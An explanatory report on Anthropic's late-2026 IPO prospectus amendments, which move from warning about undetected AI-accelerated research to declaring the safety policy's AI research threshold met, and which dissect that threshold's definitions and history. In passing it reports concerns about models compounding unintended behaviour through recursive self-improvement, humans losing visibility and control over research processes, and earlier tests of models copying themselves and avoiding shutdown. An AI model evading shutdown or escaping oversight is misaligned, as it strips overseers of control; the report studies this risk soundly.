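# Anthropic's November 2026 IPO warning that AI is speeding up AI development, and the threshold in its safety policy

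## What did Anthropic tell investors, and which documents are involved?

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops the Claude family of artificial intelligence (AI) models. In the autumn of 2026 it prepared to sell shares to the public for the first time. US law required it to publish a prospectus, which describes a company's business, finances and risks to potential investors. In the prospectus of October 26, Anthropic warned that its research might speed up significantly without the company noticing until afterwards. In a revised prospectus on November 10, it told investors that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold is the point at which AI can take over, or dramatically speed up, AI development.

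In a version between those two, on November 2, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares all three versions of the passage. As of November 12, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so investors and the public had to learn of the determination from the prospectus.

Securities law required Anthropic to file the prospectus and its revisions. Anthropic adopted its safety policy voluntarily, and it publishes regular assessments of its models under that policy.

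### The registration statement and its amendments

A company that wants to offer shares to the American public first files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. For an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, this is usually Form S-1. The prospectus makes up most of an S-1, according to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on IPOs. Anyone can read an S-1 in EDGAR, the SEC's online database.

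The prospectus has a section called "Risk Factors", in which the company describes things that could make the investment lose value. The warning about accelerating research is one of many risk factors in Anthropic's S-1. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, commented on others, which concern the supply of computing power, dependence on staff, rival AI developers, lawsuits and regulation.

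Companies usually amend an S-1 after its first public version. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the information in the preliminary prospectus "is not complete and may be changed" and that the shares may not be sold until the registration statement becomes effective. Until then, the company may file as many amendments, labeled S-1/A, as it needs. Anthropic's amendments were new versions of the prospectus rather than lists of corrections, so readers have to compare versions to find a changed sentence.

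Some amendments respond to written comments from SEC staff, who review the S-1. The company answers with letters and revised text. *What's the Deal* (2022), freewritings.law's guide to the IPO process, estimates that the first comments take about 30 days and later rounds about 10. The staff also search websites, databases and press articles for information that contradicts the prospectus or should be in it, so they could compare Anthropic's prospectus with the safety reports on its website.

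Other amendments update the accounts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, described Anthropic's first amendment as one of these, because it extended the financial statements in the October S-1 from June 30 to September 30. Mowshowitz had predicted on October 28 that the next amendment would contain the third-quarter results. An amendment in early November was therefore routine in itself, and Anthropic added the new safety wording to it.

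It is not yet public whether SEC staff asked for any of that wording. The *Investor Bulletin* explains that the SEC posts its staff's comment letters no sooner than 20 business days after a registration statement becomes effective. For Anthropic, that means mid-December 2026 at the earliest. The SEC also does not vouch for a prospectus it has reviewed. Anthropic had to state on the cover that the SEC had neither approved the shares nor "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

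The main steps of the share sale were these:

- **June 1, 2026.** Anthropic submitted a draft S-1 to the SEC confidentially, a procedure that lets the staff review a draft before the public sees it. Anthropic announced the submission without a price or a number of shares, and described it as giving the company "the option to go public". The date comes from TensorFeed, a website that reported the announcement.
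- **October 26.** Anthropic filed the S-1 publicly. It left the price and the number of shares blank.
- **November 2.** Anthropic filed Amendment No. 1, with the third-quarter results and the statement that it might soon meet the threshold. The price and the number of shares remained blank.
- **November 10.** Anthropic filed Amendment No. 2, in which it reported that it had met the threshold. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) was also the first version with a price range and a number of shares.
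- **November 17.** Anthropic filed Amendment No. 3. By then the Nasdaq stock exchange had approved the listing, as the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) records.
- **November 19.** Trading in the shares began on Nasdaq under the symbol "ANT".

Anthropic and its selling stockholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion, in the largest IPO on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, Associated Press).

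### The safety policy and the reports under it

The threshold comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's voluntary framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its AI models. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risks" to mean the gravest harms that advanced AI could do, such as threatening humanity's survival or deeply destabilizing the systems the world depends on. It published the first version of the policy in September 2023 and has revised it many times since. Anthropic (2026) called version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, a comprehensive rewrite. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund judged it the most significant update so far. When Anthropic filed its S-1, the version in force was *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), which took effect on July 8.

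A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, or of reliance on AI, at which Anthropic believes that developers need stronger protections. Version 3.4 contains four:

- AI that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons of a known kind.
- AI that can stand in for the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of that kind.
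- AI systems that people rely on so heavily, and that have so much access to sensitive assets, that they could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences later.
- AI that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security.

The prospectus concerns the last of these. Anthropic for now applies it only to research on AI itself, and this report calls it the AI research threshold. Anthropic would meet it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled and this was plausibly due in substantial part to automation. Anthropic singles out AI research partly because AI systems are already strong in that field, and partly because it thinks that if AI speeds up AI research, the dangers behind the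 other three thresholds could also develop very quickly.

Under the RSP, the threshold is met when Anthropic determines that it is, and no single test settles the question. This is why the November 10 amendment uses the word "determination." Anthropic has announced such judgments before. On February 10, 2026, under an earlier version of the policy, it stated on its policy page that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI research threshold then in force, but added that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. The November determination had a different result, and Anthropic published it in a different place.

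Two kinds of safety report also bear on the determination:

- A Risk Report is Anthropic's assessment, every three to six months, of the catastrophic risks from its models taken together and of whether the benefits justify those risks.
- A system card is the document on capabilities and safety tests that Anthropic publishes with a new model.

In a Risk Report, Anthropic must cover every model it has released to the public, along with any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. It must also discuss whether it believes it has crossed the thresholds in the RSP. A system card deals mainly with one model at one point in time. This difference matters for the events of November because Anthropic can reach one conclusion about a single model in a system card and another about the overall course of its research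 elsewhere.

The most recent Risk Report before the share sale dates from August 2026. On November 5, between the first and second amendments, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its review of Anthropic's evidence on acceleration. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, then Anthropic's newest released model, is dated November 9, one day before the second amendment.

### Recursive self-improvement and AI that assists researchers

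Much public discussion of faster AI research concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor, the successor does the same more capably, and so on. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic set out the company's view in its mid-2026 essay *When AI builds itself*. They described a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor" and added, "We are not there yet, and recursive self-improvement is not inevitable."

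AI can speed up research a great deal without reaching recursive self-improvement. Favaro and Clark traced how the division of labour at Anthropic had changed. People wrote code and documents themselves until 2023, then began asking chatbots for short pieces of code and copying the results into their files. From 2025, AI agents, which are models that carry out a series of steps on their own, wrote and edited whole files. By mid-2026, agents could run code and hand hours of work to other agents. AI carried out more of the work at each stage, but people still decided which problems mattered, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Recursive self-improvement would require AI to take over those decisions too.

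The two situations also differ in what limits the speed of progress. Where people still direct the research, speeding up one part of the process helps only until another part becomes the bottleneck. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. At Anthropic, for example, human review had already become a constraint once Claude was producing much more code. A large gain in what each researcher produces can therefore yield a much smaller gain in how fast the models improve. Under full recursive self-improvement, Favaro and Clark expected the pace to depend on the availability of computing power and on how quickly AI systems found more efficient methods. People would move mostly into oversight and checking.

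Favaro and Clark also saw the greater danger in that shift. Today's models occasionally behave in ways their developers did not intend. If such models built their successors, they wrote, those faults could compound from one generation to the next, becoming more frequent and less well understood until people lost control of the systems. They also thought it possible that the models would prove reliable enough to find better safety methods than people have, and listed this among the questions they were least certain about.

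Favaro and Clark thought Anthropic was probably heading for one of the futures they described, in which AI does most of the development work while people set the direction and judge the results. Anthropic could meet the AI research threshold in that future. A doubling in the pace of progress meets it if automation accounts for enough of the doubling, whether or not any model can build its successor unaided. So the November 10 determination is not an announcement that recursive self-improvement has begun.

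Mowshowitz read the October S-1 as presenting "closing the loop", another name for recursive self-improvement, as the core of Anthropic's business plan. He also read it as conceding that the company would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. On that reading, Anthropic was asking investors to fund the same acceleration that it listed among the risks.

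## How did the wording change from one filing to the next?

Anthropic revised the passage on AI-accelerated research twice in 15 days. It added statements on the threshold, and on November 2 it also admitted that it had already failed to notice an acceleration in time.

| Subject | October 26 (S-1) | November 2 (Amendment No. 1) | November 10 (Amendment No. 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing an acceleration | "may not identify" one until afterwards | adds "in the past not identified" | admission kept |
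| AI research threshold | no statement that it was near | "may imminently meet" | "made a determination that we have met this threshold" |
| Stated basis | none | internal estimates and expectations for future models | expectations for future models and overall rate of progress |
| Current models | no statement | none designated as exceeding the threshold | line removed |
| Underlying data | no statement | assessment continuing | assessment continuing |
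| Consequences | no statement | considering changes to the RSP | "evaluating the implications" |
| Safeguards falling behind capabilities | probably present | present | not confirmed |
| Loss of "visibility" over processes | not confirmed | not confirmed | apparently present |

### October 26: warnings about what could happen

In the October S-1, as Zinner quotes it, Anthropic warned that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its rate of development until afterwards. It did not say that this had ever happened.

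The sentences around this one are harder to date. The best evidence is a November 2 article about the first amendment from TechCrunch, an American technology news site. *Anthropic підійшов дуже близько до створення самозбудованого ШІ* (Сизов, 2026) appears to be a Ukrainian translation of that article, with the passage's new words in bold.

The passage in that translation begins with the warning about safeguards. Anthropic wrote that its growing use of AI to speed up its own research could increase its models' capabilities faster than it can develop, test and introduce matching security and alignment measures. Alignment measures are meant to keep a model's behaviour in line with its developers' intentions. The safeguards warning is in plain type, as is most of the next sentence, which contains the October warning about noticing an acceleration too late.

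The sentence on safeguards therefore probably dates from October. The warning about late detection begins with "as a result", so something had to come before it, which supports that date. But the bold type does not mark the edits precisely. It starts halfway through the sentence on the threshold, and the opening words, left in plain type, make little sense without the rest.

In *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*, a short article on the news site El-Balad, Hunt (2026) treated all of these warnings as new, writing that the gap between capabilities and control mechanisms was "now part of Anthropic's own disclosure". If the bold type is right, Anthropic had disclosed that gap a week earlier.

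Anthropic also wrote that using AI to create more capable AI could pose significant safety risks, especially if it greatly increased the pace of progress. It added that the RSP covers this area and sets out plans for monitoring and reducing the risks as the company approaches what others have called recursive self-improvement. Сизов and IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese article that closely follows the same report, both quote this before turning to what Anthropic added on November 2, so the wording is probably also from October. The subject certainly came up that month, since Mowshowitz was discussing it on October 28.

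Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" in the October S-1. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company mentioned existential risk (the danger that AI could end or permanently cripple human civilisation) only briefly and treated most alignment problems as ordinary business matters. The filing's sentences on accelerated research partly support this criticism, because they describe what could happen and give no example of it having happened.

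### November 2: an admission and a forecast

The first addition was a few words long. In the earlier filing, Anthropic wrote that it might not identify a significant acceleration in time. In the later one, it wrote that it had "in the past not identified" one until afterwards, and might fail to do so again. In the sentences that Zinner, Сизов and IT之家 quote, Anthropic did not say when this had happened, how large the acceleration was or how it was eventually discovered.

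Januschewsky (2026), in *Anthropic RSI-Warnung*, a German-language article for small businesses, called this the most interesting sentence in the new version and complained that most reports left it out. Hunt left it out, while Сизов and IT之家 listed it first among the additions but wrongly summarised it as saying that Anthropic had used AI to develop models whose leaps in ability it did not recognise at the time. The quoted text is about the company's rate of development. A developer could measure every new model correctly and still realise only later that the improvements had been coming faster than before.

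Anthropic then wrote that its internal estimates and its expectations for future models "indicate that we may imminently meet" the RSP's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", as Rijo quotes it. This threshold concerns a doubling in the pace of progress, not the replacement of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic gave no date and, as Hunt pointed out, did not identify the evidence behind the forecast.

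This sentence begins with "for example" in both the Ukrainian and Chinese translations. It comes directly after the admission about late detection, so Anthropic was presenting the approaching threshold as an example of an acceleration that it might notice too late. The example is odd because in this case Anthropic was giving advance notice.

Anthropic then qualified the forecast, writing, "We have not designated any of our current models as exceeding this threshold." It added that it was continuing to assess the underlying data. This was not a finding that every current model was below the threshold, and Anthropic could still have designated a model later.

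Some of the coverage lost this distinction. Hunt writes in the opening paragraph that current models "have not crossed it yet", but keeps to Anthropic's wording in a later paragraph. IT之家 translates Anthropic as concluding that no existing model has crossed the line.

Reports also differ on a sentence about human control. According to Hunt, Anthropic did not anticipate being able to use Claude safely to design and build successive generations of models without meaningful human supervision. IT之家 translated the sentence as saying that Anthropic did not intend to do so, and described it as a promise. Hunt's version, a prediction about safety, is closer to the English text. Anthropic added that it was considering changes to the RSP to keep people in control of the development of its most advanced models.

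Anthropic must have edited the passage about research speed for reasons other than updating the accounts, since the third-quarter results did not require any change to it. Rijo found several other parts of the prospectus unchanged in substance, including the governance structure, the list of 22 underwriters and the customer figures.

### November 10: a determination

Eight days later, Anthropic wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

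Three things changed in that sentence. The most obvious is the tense, because Anthropic had now met the threshold. Anthropic also took responsibility for the judgment more directly. On November 2 it had written that estimates and expectations "indicate" something, while on November 10 it reported its own decision. Finally, both versions cite expectations for future models, but the later one replaces "internal estimates" with "our overall rate of progress". This suggests that Anthropic was now relying partly on progress it had already made, though its earlier estimates may also have covered past progress.

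Anthropic also deleted the line saying it had not designated any current model. The deletion does not mean that a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold.

Both filings included the sentence "We continue to assess the underlying data," but in different contexts. On November 2, it followed the statement that Anthropic had designated no current model, which left room for Anthropic to change its mind later. On November 10, it accompanied a determination Anthropic had already made. Zinner's quotations don't show whether further assessment could reverse that determination.

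Anthropic added that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and that further reports would follow. Investors therefore learned of the determination before Anthropic had explained what it would do differently. Zinner also noted that the new version did not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

Zinner also quotes Anthropic as saying that its use of AI systems "has already been accelerating our research and development", and that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". Lagging indicators show a change only some time after it has happened. A company that relies on them will tend to notice an acceleration late, which helps to explain the warning that Anthropic had included since October. IT之家's long extract from the November 2 passage has no equivalent of either phrase. Anthropic may have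 added them on November 10, or they may come from another part of the prospectus.

The November 10 wording is less well supported than the version before it, because it rests on Zinner's quotations in a newsletter article that names a bot as co-author. Other sources give some reason to trust these quotations. Rijo quotes the same words as Zinner, "may imminently meet", from the November 2 version, and Hunt's paraphrase of the line about current models agrees with the sentence Zinner quotes. The October wording also has some outside support, because the passage in Сизов's article, with the bold text left out, is close to the sentence Zinner gives for that version.

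### The warning about losing visibility

Zinner also quotes a warning that as Anthropic uses Claude to speed up its own work, the company "may lose visibility across certain processes", and that those processes could become "difficult for any individual or group of humans to understand and control."

It is unclear when Anthropic added this warning. Zinner quotes it while discussing the November 10 filing but doesn't say whether it was new. Hunt did not mention it when reporting on the first amendment, but that article is only a few paragraphs long, so the warning could have been in the prospectus since October.

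Anthropic's concern here is that people would no longer be able to follow how the work was being done, whereas the sentence on safeguards was about protections arriving too late for the models that needed them.

The warnings are more serious together than separately. If capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards, Anthropic could in principle slow down until the safeguards caught up. But it would have to notice the acceleration in time, which it had admitted failing to do before, and it would need people who understood the research processes well enough to intervene.

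### The filings after November 10

Zinner's comparison dates from November 12 and ends with Amendment No. 2, so it is unclear whether Anthropic changed the passage again in Amendment No. 3 on November 17 or in the final prospectus.

On the cover of Amendment No. 3, Anthropic proposed to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The final sale had more shares at a higher price, so the final prospectus must have differed from Amendment No. 3 in at least those figures. The "Risk Factors" section begins on page 26 of the October S-1 and page 30 of Amendment No. 3. The additional pages come before the section, so they do not show whether Anthropic edited anything inside it.

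### What Anthropic told the press and the public

The first reports on the November 2 amendment covered Anthropic's finances. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported for Fortune that morning that quarterly revenue had risen to $17 billion, growth had slowed and the company had returned to an operating loss. Nolan did not mention the new wording on AI research in the risk factors, which TechCrunch reported later that day.

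Hunt's article opens with the claim that Anthropic "told TechCrunch" about the new risk factors. Hunt was probably summarising TechCrunch's account of the amendment, not reporting a separate statement to the site. Everything Hunt attributes to the company matches the text of the amendment, and Сизов and IT之家 attribute the same material to the filing.

In its sentence on the threshold, Anthropic referred only to accelerated progress, but Сизов, IT之家 and Hunt all treated the threshold as Anthropic's own definition of recursive self-improvement. The headlines also went further than the filing. Сизов's title describes Anthropic as "very close" to creating AI that builds itself, and Januschewsky objected that similar headlines elsewhere were not quite right.

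Zinner found no announcement of the November 10 determination outside the prospectus. The newest dated entry on Anthropic's policy page was still the August Risk Report. The closest thing to advance notice was Anthropic's statement in the Mythos 5.2 system card that it planned "to publish more soon on overall trends in acceleration."

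## What does the AI research threshold say?

Anthropic sets out the threshold in version 3.4 of the RSP, in a table row titled "Automated R&D in key domains" (R&D is research and development). The domains include energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI. Such a broad description is hard to check against evidence, so Anthropic added a more specific test for AI research. Anthropic meets the test if models could replace its researchers (the substitution route) or if automation helps to double the pace of AI progress (the pace route). The November filings concern the pace route.

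### The substitution route

Anthropic meets the threshold by this route if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at competitive cost. The models would not also have to replace other employees, such as lawyers and sales staff.

The words "fully" and "entire" make this a demanding test, because models would have to do the hardest parts of the work as well as the routine ones. If models could write all the code and run every experiment, but Anthropic still needed a dozen senior scientists to decide which experiments were worth running, Anthropic would not meet this test. The test is about what models can do, so Anthropic could meet it without dismissing anyone.

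Anthropic defines competitive cost as "within a factor of 5", which presumably means up to five times the cost of the staff. If Anthropic spent $1 billion a year on its researchers (an invented figure), models that could do the same work for $4 billion would count, but models that needed $20 billion of computing power would not.

This route has no condition on speed, so models that worked only as fast as the current staff would still qualify. But they could later change the pace of research, because Anthropic could expand its research workforce by buying computing power instead of hiring people.

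### The pace route

The pace route depends on what Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic has to judge that all of these conditions hold:

- It observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to AI research.
- That rate is also double the fastest sustained progress it has observed without such contributions.
- The automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.
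- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The words "observe or expect" allow Anthropic to rely on a forecast, even if it has not yet measured a doubling. The policy does not specify how confident Anthropic has to be or how far ahead it may look, so the wording covers an expectation about 2028 as well as one about the next three months.

Anthropic measures progress in "AI aggregate capabilities", meaning the overall ability of AI systems. A sudden improvement in mathematics alone would not necessarily count. The policy doesn't name an index or tests for measuring it, so Anthropic has to choose how to measure overall ability.

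Doubling means achieving in one year the progress that would take two years at the baseline pace. Anthropic's example uses the two main ways of improving a model, which are using more computing power ("compute") and finding algorithms that need less of it. Each contributes a threefold gain in a baseline year, so together they give a ninefold gain. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a doubled pace means an 81-fold gain in one year. Because gains compound, an 18-fold gain in one year would be only about 1.3 times the baseline pace.

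The baseline has two parts. One is an estimate of how fast AI would be improving now if AI systems were not contributing significantly to the research. Anthropic can't observe this rate because its researchers use AI. The other is the fastest extended progress Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models. Anthropic has to find that progress has doubled relative to both, so it must be double the higher of the two.

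The three-generation rule keeps a brief spurt from becoming the baseline. Short periods can produce extreme figures. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two*, for example, gives a speed-up of 4.28 times over about two months. But Anthropic did not set a minimum period for the faster pace it compares with that baseline.

The baseline in version 3.4 has no calendar years. Press accounts of the November filings differ on this, probably because earlier versions used 2018 to 2024. Anthropic dropped those years in April 2026, so any account that measures the doubling against them is using an old definition.

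Anthropic set a fairly low standard of proof for the cause of a doubling. It need only be "plausible" that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation, rather than to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity. Anthropic has not attached a percentage to "substantially".

The condition about further acceleration reflects the main worry behind the threshold, the feedback loop of recursive self-improvement. A tool that doubled the pace once and then had no further effect would be less dangerous because developers would have time to adjust. Economic modelling can address whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself, and Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a paper on this question for METR in July 2026. Anthropic joined this condition to the one about cause with the words "such that". It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic needs separate evidence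 of further acceleration or assumes it follows from AI's share in the doubling.

### An invented example

Suppose that an index of AI capabilities normally rises by 10 points a year and now rises by 20. The numbers here are invented and describe no real index. The extra 10 points could come from more compute, more staff or AI systems doing research, in very different proportions:

| Points a year | Mostly compute | Mixed | Mostly AI |
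|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline rise | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Extra from more compute | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Extra from more staff | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Extra from AI doing research | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Total rise | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The pace doubles in every column. In the "mostly compute" case, AI supplies a tenth of the extra progress, so it would be hard to call the doubling substantially attributable to automation. In the "mostly AI" case, that description fits well. In the mixed case, AI supplies 40% of the extra progress, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that is substantial.

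AI's share of the speedup matters only if the pace has doubled. If the index rose by 17 points in a year instead of 10, Anthropic would not meet the threshold, even if AI supplied all seven extra points. A rise of 20 points would also fall short if the index had once risen by 12 points a year for three generations of models without AI's help, because the threshold would then be 24 points.

The example also exposes an ambiguity in the baseline that the policy does not resolve. In the "mostly AI" case, the extra compute and staff would presumably still be there if AI contributed nothing, and the index would rise by 13 points a year. Anthropic could argue that 13 points is the baseline, so a doubling would take 26 and a rise of 20 falls short. Or it could use the normal 10 points as the baseline and find that 20 is a doubling. Anthropic lists compute and staff as rival explanations for a doubling,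 which makes most sense if the baseline excludes the extra amounts of both. Otherwise, AI would account for the whole doubling by definition, and the condition about cause would add little.

### Why doubling productivity does not double progress

Anthropic explains in a footnote to the threshold that doubling the inputs to research "does not necessarily double the rate of progress". Even if researchers get twice as much done by using AI, models may not improve twice as fast.

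In a research cycle that takes 10 days, researchers might spend four days designing an experiment, writing code and studying the results, and six days waiting while computers train and test a model. If AI halves the time the researchers' own work takes, from four days to two, the whole cycle takes eight days. Doubling the researchers' productivity therefore makes the cycle 1.25 times as fast (10 ÷ 8).

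The general formula is Amdahl's law, mentioned earlier in connection with bottlenecks. If a fraction *p* of the cycle becomes *s* times as fast, the whole cycle becomes 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*) times as fast. With *p* = 0.4, the results are:

| Researchers' work becomes | Whole cycle becomes |
|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 1.25 times as fast |
| 4 times as fast | 1.43 times as fast |
| 10 times as fast | 1.56 times as fast |
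| instantaneous | 1.67 times as fast |

In this example, making the researchers faster could not by itself double the pace, because the six days of waiting would remain. Anthropic would have to shorten the wait as well. It could buy more computers, but that speed-up would count as an effect of compute. It could also use AI to find smaller experiments that answer the same questions, and that speed-up would count towards AI's share.

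The calculation assumes that each cycle produces the same amount of progress. The pace would rise by more than 25% if AI helped researchers choose better experiments, and by less if the extra experiments were less promising ones they would otherwise have skipped. A survey in which staff reported that AI had doubled their output would therefore be relevant to the threshold, but it would not show that Anthropic had met it.

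### How the definition has changed since 2023

Anthropic has rewritten the test several times, and the baseline has changed along with it:

| Version | What would meet the threshold | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | No AI research threshold | None |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | AI automates the work of an entry-level researcher, or two years of progress happen in one | Early 2018 to early 2024, for the pace test |
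| 2.1 and 2.2 (March and May 2025) | The same two tests, as separate thresholds | Early 2018 to early 2024, for the pace test |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model could compress two years of progress into one | 2018 to 2024 |
| 3.1 to 3.3 (April and May 2026) | Models could replace all research staff, or the pace doubles with AI as a substantial cause | The pace expected without significant AI contributions |
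| 3.4 (July 2026) | The same two routes, with a stricter pace route | The expected pace, and also the fastest sustained pace observed, both without significant AI contributions |

**September 2023.** In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) mentioned AI research only in an "early guess" about the dangers of later models. The concern was that someone might steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and that these would greatly help "a malicious AI development program" build other models. The current threshold instead concerns the pace of AI progress anywhere, including inside Anthropic. The autonomy tests in the 2023 version covered a separate question, whether a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

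In October 2024, Anthropic introduced the first formal AI research threshold in version 2.0 of its safety policy. It said that AI that advanced its own development could improve faster than Anthropic could evaluate it and deal with the new risks, and might also be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields. A model would reach the threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher or cause "dramatic acceleration" in effective scaling.

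Effective compute is a way of expressing all improvements as if they came from more computing power. If a better algorithm improves a model as much as ten times the computing power would have done, it counts as a tenfold increase. In version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between early 2018 and early 2024. It reached that figure by multiplying three others:

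- 4.2-fold annual growth in the computing power used to train leading models
- a 2.8-fold annual gain from more efficient algorithms
- a threefold annual gain from improvements made after the main training run, which Anthropic called an informal estimate

Two years of growth at that rate would be a 1,225-fold increase (35 × 35), which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. So the threshold was roughly a 1,000-fold increase in one year, observed or projected, for the world's most capable model. Squaring the annual rate makes the threshold sensitive to the estimates behind it. If the informal figure had been two instead of three, annual growth would have been about 24-fold and the threshold about 550-fold.

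The ninefold and 81-fold figures in version 3.4 are far smaller, but they illustrate the arithmetic and are not a new estimate of past growth. An 81-fold year would be only about 1.24 times the normal pace under the old 35-fold baseline.

The 2024 threshold was about AI causing an acceleration, but Anthropic wrote that a large enough increase in effective compute would show this, whatever caused the increase. Taken literally, this means a company could have triggered the threshold by buying an enormous number of chips.

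At that time Anthropic also had an easier, preliminary test. If a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a skilled person two to eight hours, Anthropic would conclude that the model had not reached the threshold.

In March 2025, Anthropic split the threshold into two levels. AI R&D-4 covered the automation of an entry-level researcher, and AI R&D-5 covered dramatic acceleration. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) kept the 2018–2024 baseline and the 35-fold estimate from the year before. Its changelog lists the split alongside more detailed safeguards for each level, and AI R&D-5 required stronger security. Two months later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) left both definitions unchanged.

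On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, the lower level, but wrote that ruling this level out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced both levels with a single threshold, which Anthropic would meet when it determined that a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. The new threshold no longer included the entry-level researcher or the 1,000-fold figure.

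Anthropic did not give a separate reason for this change in the changelog. In the policy's introduction to its thresholds, it explained more generally that AI was developing too fast for it to specify in advance which evaluations would show that a threshold had been passed. Anthropic removed the lower bar just as it was struggling to show that its models were still below it. However, it had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for its most capable new models whether or not they reached AI R&D-4, and it published one for Claude Opus 4.6 on the day of that decision.

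In April 2026, Anthropic clarified the February wording after readers pointed out that it could refer to AI doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic said it meant the rate of capability improvement and revised the text.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) was the first to contain the substitution and pace routes. It replaced the 2018 to 2024 baseline with an estimate of current progress without AI, and it required automation to be a plausible cause of the doubling, which closed the gap in the 2024 test. Anthropic called the updates minor on its policy page. In the changelog it described them as mostly clarifications, but acknowledged that the new definition of the threshold involved "some substantive changes" to reflect its intent better. The changelog is more accurate, because a company could meet the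 February definition and miss the April one, or the reverse, depending on how fast AI would be progressing without AI's help.

**July 2026.** The April baseline created a new problem. Suppose the invented index has always risen by 10 points a year, but sources of progress other than AI are contributing less and less. Without AI, the index would now rise by only four points a year, but with AI it still rises by 10. Progress is then 2.5 times as fast as expected without AI, even though it is no faster than in the past.

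Anthropic decided that a case like this should not count, because if other factors kept slowing progress while AI sped it up, there could be a strong argument that the trend would simply continue. It therefore added the comparison with the fastest sustained progress it had observed. The July version also required a trend that "seems likely to" lead to greater acceleration, whereas the April version required only one that "could lead to" it. Both changes made the pace route harder to meet, so the November determination came under a stricter test than the one in force in April.

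In the same changelog entry, Anthropic wrote that the threshold "is intended to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement". This partly supports the journalists who treated the threshold as Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement. But the conditions are looser than that description, because Anthropic can meet them while people still design the next model.

### Criticisms of the definition

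METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's discussion of AI research in its February Risk Report in May. Among other problems, METR thought that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. This criticism also bears on how a threshold should work. A definition that required AI to replace every researcher would miss a large acceleration in which people were still involved. The pace route covers that case if the acceleration reaches a full doubling.

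This part of the policy has no warning level below a doubling in the pace of progress. An 80% increase caused entirely by AI would not meet the threshold. Anthropic acknowledges in version 3.4 that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding protections, but it has not done so. It has also removed the software tasks that served as an early checkpoint in the 2024 policy, and AI R&D-4, which was a separate, lower level.

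Anthropic has also conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", meaning it is hard to turn into a test that someone can apply. Applying it is even harder for outsiders, because much of the result depends on Anthropic's own estimates of what would have happened without AI.

Whether the threshold has been met can depend on the choice of baseline. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, an analysis by the AI trends research group Epoch AI, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, compared with a steady trend from 2023 onward. The group linked this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their abilities grew roughly two to three times as fast as those of other models. If developers achieved that faster growth without significant help from AI, and sustained it for three generations, it belongs in Anthropic's baseline,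 and the pace would have to double again to meet the threshold. If AI was already contributing significantly by then, the right comparison is the slower, earlier trend, and the growth Epoch AI measured could itself be a doubling.

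## What evidence of acceleration had Anthropic published itself?

Anthropic had published evidence about AI's part in its research before the November determination, in two Risk Reports, an essay, several system cards and the October prospectus. Most of it concerns how much work Claude does, or how well, and much less concerns how fast the models are improving, which is what matters for the pace route.

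### February 2026: steady progress, with low confidence

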